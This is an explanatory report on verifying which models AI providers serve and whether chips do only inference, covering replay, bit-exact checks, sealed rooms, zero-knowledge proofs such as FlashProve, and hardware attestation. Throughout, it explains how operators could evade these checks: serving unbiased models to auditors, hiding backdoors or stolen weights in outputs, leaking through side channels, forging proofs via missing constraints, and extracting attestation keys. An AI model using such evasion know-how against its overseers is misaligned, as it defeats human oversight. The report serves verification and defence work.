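Replaying a training run can show how a developer produced a model, but not which model its customers later use. A provider might save money by sending some requests to a smaller model, or sell a version that failed its safety tests under the name of one that passed. Under a treaty that halted training, a verifier would also want to know that the chips were only answering requests. Replay helps with both problems, although its value for the second depends heavily on whose hardware runs the replay.

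### Comparing answers from outside

The simplest check requires no more access to the public service than any customer has. A verifier sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the registered model. Language models choose their tokens partly at random, so identical models can give different answers to the same prompt. The verifier therefore compares how often each answer appears.

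If the registered model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time and a substitute does so 50% of the time, the verifier needs about 270 answers to tell which one is deployed, with a 5% chance of error in either direction. If the two rates differ by only one percentage point, the verifier needs about 100 times as many answers.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the full text of answers. With an average of ten samples per prompt, its test detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time. When the test was applied to 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models, 11 gave a different mix of answers from the weights Meta had released. A provider can have an innocent reason for this, such as compressing the weights to save memory.

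Tests of this kind are suited to catching careless or cost-cutting substitutions. A provider that recognises the auditor's account or prompts can send those requests to the genuine model and everyone else's to another. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions "fairwashing", in which a provider serves a biased model to users and an unbiased one to auditors. A model with a backdoor is also hard to catch, because the auditor is unlikely to type the trigger.

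### Replaying recorded requests

A provider cannot give auditors special treatment if the verifier chooses which requests to check after the provider has answered them. The provider records each prompt, answer, random seed and the settings used, and commits to the record with a hash. The verifier then reruns a sample of the prompts on the declared weights. If network taps supply the hashes, the provider cannot leave requests out. The same records could show that safety testers examined the claimed model and not a decoy, according to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*.

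Rounding differences cause problems here, as they do in training. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then differs. Verifiers avoid this by feeding the recorded answer into the declared model and checking, at each position, whether it would have chosen the next recorded token.

Karvonen and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *DiFR*. The provider and the verifier use the same random seed, so an honest provider's tokens should nearly always match the verifier's. The test was tried on a model whose weights the provider had compressed to four bits each. Given 300 tokens from an honest provider and 300 from the altered model, it ranked the altered model as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time. When the provider also supplied a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal numbers, two tokens were enough.

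Those figures measure how well the test separates the two cases, and the false-alarm rate depends on the verifier's cutoff. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg et al., 2025) uses a cutoff that wrongly flagged 0.01% of honest output from a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. At that setting, a thief hiding stolen weights in the model's answers could use less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity, which would slow the theft more than 200-fold.

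### Matching every bit

Any tolerance leaves a dishonest provider some room to hide messages or extra work. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that much of this tolerance is unnecessary. Two common programs for running language models, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, usually gave identical bits each time they repeated a calculation under the same conditions. Even different copies of the same Nvidia chip, rented from different companies, agreed exactly. For a verifier to reproduce the result, the provider has to record:

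- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format it used to serve them
- how it divided the model among several chips
- the versions of all software, including any custom code
- the batch size, meaning how many requests the chips processed together, at each step

Only the batch size changes often. Recording it takes one whole number per step, so the overhead is negligible and the software runs at full speed. The alternative is code that gives the same result at any batch size. Thinking Machines Lab's version reduced throughput by about 20%, although DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the code behind its V4 models. *EigenAI* (2026) also makes results repeatable by fixing the exact driver and software versions and forbidding operations whose order can vary. Its verifier then only has to compare two strings of bytes.

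The verifier does not need the same type of chip as the provider. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding decision of Nvidia's A100, H100, L40 and L40S. In a test on one attention block of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched the real chip's.

Sampling keeps the amount of computation needed for this emulation manageable. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, checking 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each takes about 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP. Three server processors could do the basic arithmetic in a day, and Cankaya expects the emulation to take at least ten times as much processor time. If the provider misreported 0.1% of its requests, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

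That chance assumes 3,200 independent draws, but the requests in the calculation come from 50 batches of 64. If a provider falsified its reports for whole batches at a time, the verifier would have only 50 independent draws, and its chance of catching the provider would fall to about 5%. The verifier should therefore draw requests from many different batches, which takes more computing if it has to rerun each batch in full.

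Exact matching can also expose work that the provider did not declare. Adding a secret request to a batch usually changes how the chip rounds calculations for the other requests, so their recorded results no longer match what the declared batch size would produce. But a provider could hide extra requests in some cases. Batches of four and five requests sometimes gave identical results, and batch size stopped affecting how the model processed prompts once they were longer than about 4,000 tokens.

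Some models cannot be replayed exactly. Kimi-K2-Thinking, for example, gave varying results because the code that unpacked its compressed weights added numbers in an unpredictable order. The emulator does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most frontier models, although several mixture-of-experts models gave repeatable results on real chips. All the experiments used Nvidia hardware, and none covered training.

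### Spot checks inside the network

A verifier can also check a calculation by repeating only part of it. In Anchuri and colleagues' method, the provider commits to every activation (the number a unit of the network passes on) used to produce an answer. The verifier picks one output unit at random and checks that its number follows from the registered weights and the numbers in the layer below. It then repeats the check on one of the units in that layer, and so on down to the prompt. If a substantially different model produced the answer, the numbers along the path do not fit the registered weights.

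The provider's extra work takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full cryptographic proof. In tests on image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, the method caught every substitute that behaved very differently from the registered model. It can't be relied on to catch a lightly modified model, and it reveals some of the weights and activations to the verifier. *TensorCommitments* (2026) proposes another way for a provider to commit to its calculations. It reports an overhead of under 1% for the provider and about 0.1% for the verifier, low enough that every answer could leave a checkable record.

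Other designs rely on isolated environments inside the processor. Jin and colleagues' block-by-block replay works for inference as well as training, and several of these environments can check different blocks at the same time. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) describes a system meant to prove to a client that an answer came from the requested model, but the client has to trust the processor's hardware and firmware.

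### Replay on the verifier's hardware

If every sampled piece of a data centre's traffic is an answer from an approved model, the chips that produced it were doing inference. But if the operator may supply any program, a successful replay shows only that the program produced the data, and that program could be a training program.

A verifier that runs the replay on its own hardware can read the program and look for training. But the operator can disguise the code, and Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for deciding what an arbitrary program does. The verifier could accept only programs written in a restricted language. Plan A would instead limit the chips to approved code and weights, so that officials examine each program once, before anyone uses it.

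A small replay cluster would be enough. Suppose it has 1% of the data centre's computing power, and each replay takes ten times as much computing as the original because the verifier uses a different type of chip. The verifier can then check one piece of work in 1,000. An operator that included 1,000 false pieces would have a 37% chance of escaping detection, and with 3,000 the chance falls to 5%. If the rules capped each piece at 10^18 FLOP, 3,000 of them would total 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

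The verifier's hardware would hold the operator's secrets, and the verifier could have built it to leak them. Replays of training have the same drawback.

### The sealed evaluation room

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a sealed room inside the monitored site for the guarded cluster that replays samples of network traffic. The cluster would release only a result, in a format both sides have agreed on in advance. Confidential data would never leave the site, even in encrypted form.

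The design assumes a worst case in which each party is a state working with all its companies and has the best hackers in the world. Neither has to trust a chip from the other. The fast chips that rerun the work are separate from the small, simple computers that check hashes and control what leaves the room. The two sides cross-check the results on equipment from different sources. Guards and cameras watch the equipment, and sensors that output only an alarm detect hidden radio or sound signals.

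No room is perfectly sealed, because a computer could signal through tiny changes in its power use or heat. Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, estimates that physical isolation could limit such leaks to some kilobits per second for less than 1% of the data centre's cost. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, contains 8 trillion bits, which would take about 250 years to leak at 1 kilobit per second. Even if the model were first compressed to a sixteenth of its size, leaking it would take about 16 years.

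The same limit does little to protect short secrets. A 500-byte description of a new training method would leak in four seconds, and a page of a customer's medical history in less than a minute. The room protects weights much better than ideas or private conversations. Allowing fewer replays does not fix this, because a single replay is enough to expose a training method.

An honest operator also needs protection from false accusations. A hash may fail to match because of cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. The paper recommends testing the system for typical false alarms before anyone relies on it, and agreeing on increasingly intrusive steps for investigating any other mismatches. The paper is a working draft, and nobody has built the full system it describes, although the engineering firm Amodo is working on a pilot version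 of the replay.

### Replay without reading the program

The operator's secrets would be safer if the operator supplied the replay hardware. The verifier would then see only hashes of the inputs and outputs, the amount of data and the amount of computation. It could not read the program, so it would need a test that distinguishes training from inference using only those two amounts.

Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, propose such a test. The operator first commits to a frozen program P, which contains the model's weights and the inference code. The work is "compartmentalised" if all the data that leaves the chips can be divided into pieces y, each with its own input x, such that:

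- P produces y from x
- x is no larger than a fixed limit
- y is no larger than a fixed limit
- the calculation uses no more than a fixed amount of computing

Ordinary inference meets these conditions because an answer depends only on the frozen weights and a prompt, while training fails them because each step builds on all the steps before it. The table compares inference and training for the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, assuming two bytes per token. Its figures come from simple formulas that leave out some of the computation very long texts require.

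| Work to reproduce | Input in addition to P | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Processing a prompt of a million tokens | 2 MB | 8 × 10^17 FLOP |
| One training step on a million tokens, from a saved state | 4.8 TB | 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP |
| The finished weights, from the start of training | 30 TB | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |

A single training step needs only three times as much computing as processing the prompt, so a limit on computing alone might not rule it out. But the step's input must include the current state of the training, which is 2.4 million times larger than the prompt. The operator could avoid supplying that state by recalculating it from the beginning, but that would exceed the computing limit. One of the paper's authors estimates that a large training run would exceed at least one of the limits by a factor of a million or more.

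The operator must write P before the traffic leaves. Otherwise, it could put the trained weights inside the program and reproduce them with no effort. The replay machine must also start without hidden data from earlier work, which is one use for memory wipes. The two sides would still need a mutually trusted way to compute the hashes.

Small amounts of fine-tuning are harder to exclude. Suppose the verifier replays one piece in 1,000 and allows outputs of up to 2 MB. An operator who split a 1 GB LoRA update into 500 false pieces would have a 61% chance of escaping the sample. Under a 20 KB limit, which is enough for an answer of about 10,000 tokens, the operator would need 50,000 false pieces, and the verifier would almost certainly sample at least one. Services that produce images or video could not work under that limit.

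Reuter and colleagues argue that no frontier training run could pass their protocols, even with an algorithm designed to defeat them. This is a strong claim because it must cover training methods that nobody has invented yet. The claim also depends on nearly exact replay, since any tolerance for rounding gives the operator a channel for hidden data.

*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a blog post by Lucid Computing, which is developing verification technology, outlines a version without replay. The operator would divide its chips into small pods and limit each pod's bandwidth, much as Plan A does for racks. A router would also send each request to a random pod, making it harder for pods to cooperate on training. This exposes no data to a verifier, but it gives no evidence of which model the pods are running.

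### When inference does the work of training

An inference-only rule relies on the assumption that a model stops improving when its weights stop changing, and that assumption is getting weaker. Reinforcement learning, for example, consists largely of inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post based on about a week's research, describes how a developer could openly generate and score the model's attempts on the 95% of its chips under verification, and use the other 5%, in covert data centres, to update the weights.

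Even a small hidden stock of chips could train a model on text generated by monitored chips. In the earlier example of synthetic data, training the 40-billion-parameter model took 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, not counting the generation of the text. The 20,000 hidden chips in Plan A's most favourable case could do that training in about eight hours. Replay would not detect this, because the text would have come from an approved model.

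Reinforcement learning has a weak point here, because the model that generates the attempts needs regular updates. The developer would have to bring new weights back into the monitored data centre, where the rules allow only approved ones. The post suggests three ways to make this harder:

- Make the chips prove that declared work accounts for more than 95% of their computing, so that little remains for secret attempts.
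- Wipe their memory every few minutes, before a new set of weights has finished loading.
- Replay enough output that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry hidden data.

Its author thinks that any one of these would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that such measures could delay progress by at least a year if governments adopted them early enough.

All three have practical problems. Generating text often leaves more than half of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle while it waits for memory, so operators would have to fill the gap with useless calculations to reach 95%. Amodo Design estimates that a wipe takes 43 minutes without the disks and more than 24 hours with them. Replay limits how much data can leave in secret, but it doesn't stop a developer from generating text openly and copying it to hidden chips. To address that, a verifier has to find the chips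 or control who receives large amounts of output.

Companies can also make their models more capable without further training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes letting models reason for longer or try a problem many times, and adding software that gives them tools and a lasting memory. In one of its illustrations, a developer uses more compute for inference and reaches with 10^24 FLOP of training a capability that would otherwise take 10^26. All of that inference would pass an inference-only check.

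The hardest case is an approved model that carries out AI research. It may write training code or test ideas for its successor while its own weights stay fixed. A verifier could examine what the model is used for. According to MIRI, recorded traffic could be used to prove that a model was not put to forbidden uses, such as developing unsafe AI. An automated reader in the sealed room could classify sampled conversations and release only the totals. Like an auditor, it would have difficulty separating safety research from other research, and users would have to accept that a machine might read what they wrote.

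Replay on the operator's own hardware offers no such option, because the verifier never sees the text. This compartmentalisation protects users' privacy, but it also prevents the verifier from detecting research. Ansari rated twenty ways of governing inference and found that companies already sell the underlying technology for fifteen, but he judged none adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself.

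## Zero-knowledge proofs of training and inference

Replaying a computation on the verifier's hardware exposes the developer's secrets. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer would do all the computation on its own chips and give the verifier a file that proves the result is correct without revealing the weights. For a long time, such proofs were far too slow for large models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) announced FlashProve, a prototype that can handle a model with 400 billion parameters, and suggested that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on pacing AI.

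### How a proof works

To show that a model with secret weights produced a particular answer to a particular prompt, a developer first commits to the weights. In FlashProve and similar systems, the developer hashes the weights in small pieces, hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left, which it publishes. It can later show that a piece belongs to the committed model by supplying the few hashes that connect the piece to the published one. A single hash of the whole file would be awkward because the proof has to refer to small parts of it.

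The developer then writes the model's computation as equations, called constraints. Take a unit that multiplies the inputs 5 and 4 by the secret weights 3 and 2, adds the products to get 23, divides by 10 and drops the remainder. With quotient q and remainder r, the constraints are:

3 × 5 + 2 × 4 = 10q + r, with r between 0 and 9

Only q = 2 and r = 3 satisfy the constraints. For functions that are hard to write as sums and products, such as exponentials, the constraint is that the input and output appear side by side in a published table. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counted about 117 billion numbers that a developer must commit to when proving one text of 4,096 tokens on a 32-billion-parameter model.

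There are too many constraints for any verifier to read, so the developer encodes them as polynomials, expressions such as x³ − 2x + 5. In simplified form, the developer builds a polynomial that equals zero everywhere if every constraint holds. If even one constraint fails, a polynomial of degree d equals zero at no more than d points, so the verifier needs to test it only at a random point. With a degree of one million and 2^124 possible points, a false proof would pass less than once in 10^31 attempts.

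The developer calculates the point by hashing everything it has committed to so far. It cannot choose the point freely, so the verifier does not have to be present to choose it. The developer could start again with slightly different data, hoping for a point at which a false proof would pass, so designers make the chance of success too small for retries to help. To check the finished proof, the verifier recalculates the hashes and tests the values at the chosen points. It needs the proof, the published commitment, the prompt and the answer.

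The values at those points still reveal a little about the weights, so the developer mixes in random numbers to hide the weights. Sable omits this step, and Solberg calculates that someone could recover the whole model from about 19,000 proofs. Sable is therefore suitable mainly for models whose weights are already public.

Cryptographers ask for three properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and the developer follows the procedure, the proof passes.
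- Soundness: if the statement is false, the developer has almost no chance of producing a proof that passes.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

A declaration is complete if the developer left nothing out. Completeness in the cryptographic sense does not guarantee this, so a developer can use a perfectly complete proof system and still train an undeclared model elsewhere.

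### FlashProve

Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, and released the code. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta, using a version that a third party had compressed to four bits per weight. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives these measurements:

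| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Model | About 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token |
| Hardware for proving | One H100 chip, 24 processor cores and about 290 GB of ordinary memory |
| Setup | About 39 minutes, enough for roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens per second |
| Computing compared with ordinary serving | About 72 times as much per GPU, or 94 times at the heaviest load |
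| Size of the commitment | 6.5 MB |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |

At that speed, a request of 1,024 tokens occupies the chip for about nine seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve is therefore more than 5,000 times faster, though different hardware may explain part of the speedup.

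By default, each proof checks only one token, the one the model should choose after the text in the request. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that Anthropic also tested an option that checks every token of a reply and found no measurable loss of speed. Neither setting would detect that a provider had cut a reply short, because the shortened reply would pass as complete.

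FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than many real conversations contain, and works only with mixture-of-experts models. It hides the weights but not the architecture, which Anthropic keeps secret even from METR's embedded evaluators. How long a proof takes to produce might also leak information about the weights, a problem Anthropic did not address in this version.

The team used Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, to prove that the protocol has all three cryptographic properties. It also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The fast C++ verifier, intended for everyday use, has no such guarantee, although the two verifiers agreed on every test proof. The program that produces the proofs also lacks a guarantee. An error in that program should not make a correct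 verifier accept a false statement, but it could expose secrets or cause honest proofs to fail.

### Integer and floating-point replies

The constraints in a zero-knowledge proof need exact whole numbers, while AI chips normally calculate with rounded floating-point numbers. FlashProve therefore proves the output of an integer version of the model. According to Solberg, the integer version's top-ranked next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

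If each position in a reply had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, a 100-token reply would match throughout about once in 1,100 attempts. In Anthropic's test, none of 192 replies generated in floating point matched the integer model's first choice at every position. So an honest provider using ordinary software would usually be unable to prove the exact replies it sent.

FlashProve's looser setting accepts some deviations, but a reply that stays within the limits could have come from another model. The provider could also serve the integer version to customers, as Solberg proposes. On one GPU, Sable proved a 4,096-token text from the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as serving, depending on the length and number of texts. Each proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices of tokens and where the reply ends. The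 integer model was somewhat worse than the original, with 8.3% higher perplexity and a score 1.4 percentage points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A treaty that allowed only approved code could require the integer version, but a company competing for customers would have less reason to accept the lower quality.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) attempts to prove floating-point replies directly. The provider serves its model as usual and records the intermediate numbers, then proves a random sample of the calculations, allowing for small rounding differences in each. At the default setting, a provider could falsify just under half of the computation in every response and still pass. Reducing that share to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work to prove. The sample must be much larger than the 300 records in the earlier examples because the provider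 derives the selection from a hash of its own records, and could try billions of versions of them to get a favourable sample.

Song also identifies a leak in systems that sometimes fail to prove honest replies. Whether a reply can be proved depends on rounding inside the model, so anyone who sees enough failures learns something about the model's hidden numbers. Song's approach is promising for commercial services but less tested than FlashProve. One of its main trials took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

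### Proofs of training

A proof of a training run's size would have to cover everything a full replay would check, from the random starting weights to the declared model, including the backward pass and the running averages at every step.

VeriML (2021) reduced the work of proving a training run by having the trainer commit to every step and then prove a random selection, as Xia and colleagues describe. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues proved whole runs in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). For an image classifier with 10 million parameters, proving one training step on 16 images took them about 15 minutes. The final proof is about 1.6 MB however long the run is, but proving a million steps at that speed would take 28 years.

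More recent work has focused on LoRA fine-tuning. VFT (2025) and VeriLoRA (2026) prove that the fine-tuning steps followed the agreed rules without revealing the trainer's private data. VFT also commits the trainer to a dataset and can enforce quotas on the data, which is closer to what a rule on training data would need. zkLLM-PoT (2026) instead proves properties of the finished checkpoint. Such a proof would provide little evidence of how much compute was used to train the model, so it would be a poor way to enforce a compute threshold.

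None of these systems comes close to proving the pre-training of a frontier model. Even if proofs of training were possible at FlashProve's 72-fold overhead, proving the 20-million-chip-hour run in the earlier example would take 1.4 billion chip-hours.

Proving only a sample of the steps would take far less computation. If the run had a million steps, each would take 20 chip-hours, and proving 300 of them at the same overhead would take 432,000 chip-hours, about 2% of the run. But the weights change at every step, and the developer would have to commit to each version in advance. If each commitment took as long as FlashProve's 39-minute setup, a million of them would add 650,000 chip-hours. Committing to the running averages would add more.

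*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed extending zero-knowledge proofs to the total amount of computation used in training.

### Why slow proofs might be enough

For inference, a verifier can also ask for proofs of a small random sample. Suppose the operator has already committed to all traffic entering and leaving the data centre, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes. Suppose also that proving a token takes a million times as much computing as generating it, roughly the overhead seen in informal tests on very small models. An operator that set aside 0.1% of its computing for proofs could then prove this share of its tokens:

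0.001 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10^-9, or one token in a billion

An operator that replaced three billion tokens with hidden data would have about a 5% chance of escaping detection. At the earlier figure of 17 bits per token, those tokens could carry about 6 GB, enough for several small LoRA updates but under 1% of a 1 TB model. By this calculation, even very slow proofs would be useful.

The calculation leaves out the text before each token. Each token depends on the whole conversation so far, so a proof that starts from the prompt has to cover the processing of every earlier token. With 10,000 earlier tokens, the overhead rises from a million to 10 billion, and the operator can prove only one token in 10 trillion. It could then falsify 30 trillion tokens with the same 5% chance of escaping detection. That is more than a day's output from the 200,000-chip data centre in Cankaya's example.

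The operator could avoid most of this work by committing to the intermediate numbers that the model stores for each token. A proof would then cover only the step from the stored numbers to the next token. But these numbers take up far more space than the token, and the operator could hide data in them. At an assumed 30 kilobytes per token, the operator could hide 90 TB in three billion false steps if the stored numbers crossed the monitored cables. Keeping the numbers inside the rack would prevent this.

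With FlashProve's overhead of 72, the same 0.1% of computing gives a much better result:

0.001 ÷ 72 ≈ 1.4 × 10^-5, or one request in 72,000

FlashProve processes the whole request, so this figure includes the earlier text, up to 1,024 tokens. An operator with 216,000 false requests would have a 5% chance of escaping detection. Even if every token in those requests carried hidden data, the total would be about 470 MB, less than half of the 1 GB LoRA update in the earlier example. The verifier would have to use the option that checks every token.

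The two overheads measure different things, so their ratio of 14,000 does not directly measure the improvement. The million-fold figure compares a proof with the generation of one token by a tiny model, for which work that doesn't depend on the model's size makes up much of the total. Anthropic instead compared GPU time for proofs of a very large model with the time the serving program vLLM took to process prompts. A chip can process a prompt's tokens together but has to generate a reply one token at a time, which is less efficient. FlashProve's overhead would probably look smaller if it were measured against the generation of replies.

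Longer texts would take more time per token to prove. In Solberg's tests, proving one text of 16,384 tokens took 57% longer than proving four texts of 4,096 tokens. If a verifier wanted to check only the last token of a 10,000-token conversation, a 72-fold overhead on every token would make the proof take 720,000 times as much computation as processing that token. Checking randomly chosen whole replies is more efficient, because the conversation before a reply has to be proved only once for all the reply's tokens. FlashProve's figure applies only if the data centre serves the integer version of the model.

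### What a valid proof leaves open

As Song points out, a valid proof shows that the provider has a record consistent with the declared model, but not which chip did the work. The proof also covers only one computation, so, like replay, it cannot reveal an undeclared training run on other chips. The verifier therefore still needs a full record of the traffic and a count of the chips.

A mistake in the constraints can also make a false statement provable. In the earlier example, if the programmer forgot to require that r be between 0 and 9, a dishonest developer could claim that 23 divided by 10 gives q = 0 and r = 23. Even with that limit, the developer could cheat because proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a fixed prime number. If that prime were 101, the developer could claim q = 12 and r = 4, because 10 × 12 + 4 = 124, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided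 by 101. The programmer therefore has to limit q as well.

Real systems use much larger primes, but they also add up far more numbers. Sable's prime is about two billion, and some sums in a large model can reach half of that or more. As a test, Solberg removed one limit from Sable's constraints, and Sable then accepted a forged proof it had previously rejected. Testing with honest proofs would not reveal a missing limit, because those proofs pass with or without it.

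Formal verification reduces this risk, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statements mean what the designers intended. Anthropic does not promise that FlashProve's paper, Lean protocol and running code all describe the same system. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by FlashProve co-author Dalal, reports a similar limit in a separate project. Dalal found strong evidence that a cryptographic paper's theorems followed from its assumptions, but did not regard this as a substitute for thorough peer review.

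Even a correct proof may not establish what the rule requires. A proof that a reply came from the model with a certain commitment is of little use unless a trusted party, such as a regulator, has confirmed which model that is. Like a successful replay, a proof that training used a committed dataset does not show that the data was allowed, unless the constraints also test for forbidden material.

The same applies to rules on safety testing. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed combining proofs of a model's answers into a certificate of its test score, so that outsiders could rely on the score without seeing the weights. The developer could still have trained the model on the test questions, or chosen a test that misses a dangerous ability.

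## Verification built into chips

A chip that signs reports about its own work could supply evidence using a small fraction of the computing that a zero-knowledge proof needs. Such a proof takes many times as much computing as the work it covers, but it is equally convincing whatever machine produced it. To rely on a chip's reports, the verifier has to trust the company that made the chip and be confident that the owner has not tampered with it.

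### Attestation step by step

A chip that supports attestation can show a distant verifier which software it has loaded:

1. During manufacture, the maker puts a secret signing key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, a small built-in program that nobody can change hashes the next program before running it. That program hashes the one after it, and so on.
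3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that the owner cannot answer with an old report.
4. The chip signs a report containing the random number, the hashes and its settings.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the chip's certificate, and the certificate against the maker's own public key.
6. The verifier compares the hashes with a list of approved software.

If the owner changes one line of the firmware (the low-level code that runs the chip), the hash changes and the last step fails. Many chips also have secure boot, which blocks firmware that the maker hasn't signed.

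An ordinary report shows what the chip loaded at the start, but not whether it then ran training or inference, because the same approved firmware can run both. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes attempts by EQTY Lab and Mithril Security to go further. In EQTY Lab's approach, the chips' keys sign a record of the first software loaded and a temporary key, which then signs all the code and data loaded later for training. An auditor with the full logs could use these signatures as evidence of how the developer trained the model.

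### Trusted execution environments

Attestation is of little use if the chip's owner can alter a program after the chip reports the program's hash. A trusted execution environment prevents this by isolating the program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the owner's operating system, usually with encrypted memory. AFTUNE, the system that replays training block by block, runs its checks in such an environment for this reason.

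Nvidia introduced this protection, which it calls "confidential computing", to its AI chips with the H100. The first version covered one GPU at a time. Papers from 2026 still repeat that limit, but the Blackwell generation can also encrypt the direct links between GPUs in a server. In January 2026 Nvidia presented its next platform, Vera Rubin, as extending the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs. Google also runs some of its Gemini models on TPUs inside a protected environment. A training run on 100,000 GPUs would still need about 1,400 of Nvidia's racks, so the verifier would have to combine the racks' reports and find out how the racks were connected.

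The slowdown from this protection depends on how much data the chips exchange. On a single H100, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most language-model requests, and almost none for large models and long texts. In tests by Lee and colleagues (2025), each training step on four protected GPUs took about eight times as long on average, because the chips had to encrypt and check every exchange. Encrypted links in newer chips should remove much of this slowdown. Nvidia claims these chips run nearly as fast with protection as without it, but that is the company's own figure and was not measured on a frontier training run.

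### Attacks on protected chips

Researchers have repeatedly broken trusted execution environments. Some attacks use only software, for example to infer secrets from timing, while others need physical access. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe the memory traffic of servers with Intel and AMD processors. They extracted keys that sign attestation reports and showed that an attacker could use such keys to make an unprotected Nvidia GPU appear protected. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind.

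That answer may satisfy a cloud customer worried mainly about remote hackers. But in AI verification the opponent may be the data centre's owner, who can open the machines in private and, if the rules are part of a treaty, can have help from a state's laboratories. The owner could use one extracted key to sign false reports until the chip's maker learned of the theft and cancelled the certificate.

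Petrie and Aarne think software protected in this way may be good enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. For treaties, they suggest adding seals, other sensors and intelligence work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* similarly argues that devices should be required to show evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, since no device can resist every attack.

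### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are a proposal for chips that rival states could both trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, develops the proposal from a concept by the researcher David Dalrymple. Each AI chip or group of chips would share a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". It would check the chip's work against agreed rules and sign a short certificate, such as "this model used less than 10^26 FLOP", without revealing anything else.

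Ideally, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. The processor can then encrypt outgoing data and give the decryption key only to approved chips, which also limits how many chips can work together. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links would take computing equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity. Encrypting only its slower connection to the wider network would take about 0.5%. They have not measured either figure.

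The easiest place for an outside company to add the processor would be the network card, which data centres can already replace. But traffic on the fast links within a rack does not pass through that card. The card could get more information by reading the AI chip's memory, although a sophisticated owner might be able to feed it false readings.

The enclosure has to protect both processors from probing. A conductive mesh in its walls can reveal cuts or drilled holes because they change the mesh's electrical properties. If the verifier only needs to know about past work, the enclosure may only need to show signs of tampering at the next inspection. To guarantee future behaviour, the enclosure must wipe its keys and disable the chip before an intruder gets through. Petrie and Aarne discuss charged capacitors that would burn out the circuits, and tiny fuses built into the chip.

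Heat makes a sealed enclosure harder to build, because a modern AI chip can give off 1,200 watts and air or liquid has to pass through a wall that is supposed to have no openings. Larger enclosures are easier to build, but one successful break-in exposes more chips, and a single failed part may force the owner to open the enclosure. Manufacturers have sold sealed security processors for decades, but in April 2025 only four products had the highest rating under the American standard for such devices. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures.

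### Counting FLOP over many chips

A chip can count its own operations, but a compute threshold applies to the whole training run. Adding up the chips' totals as data passes between them can count the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each message carried only a running total, B would report 3,000. A would then add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations.

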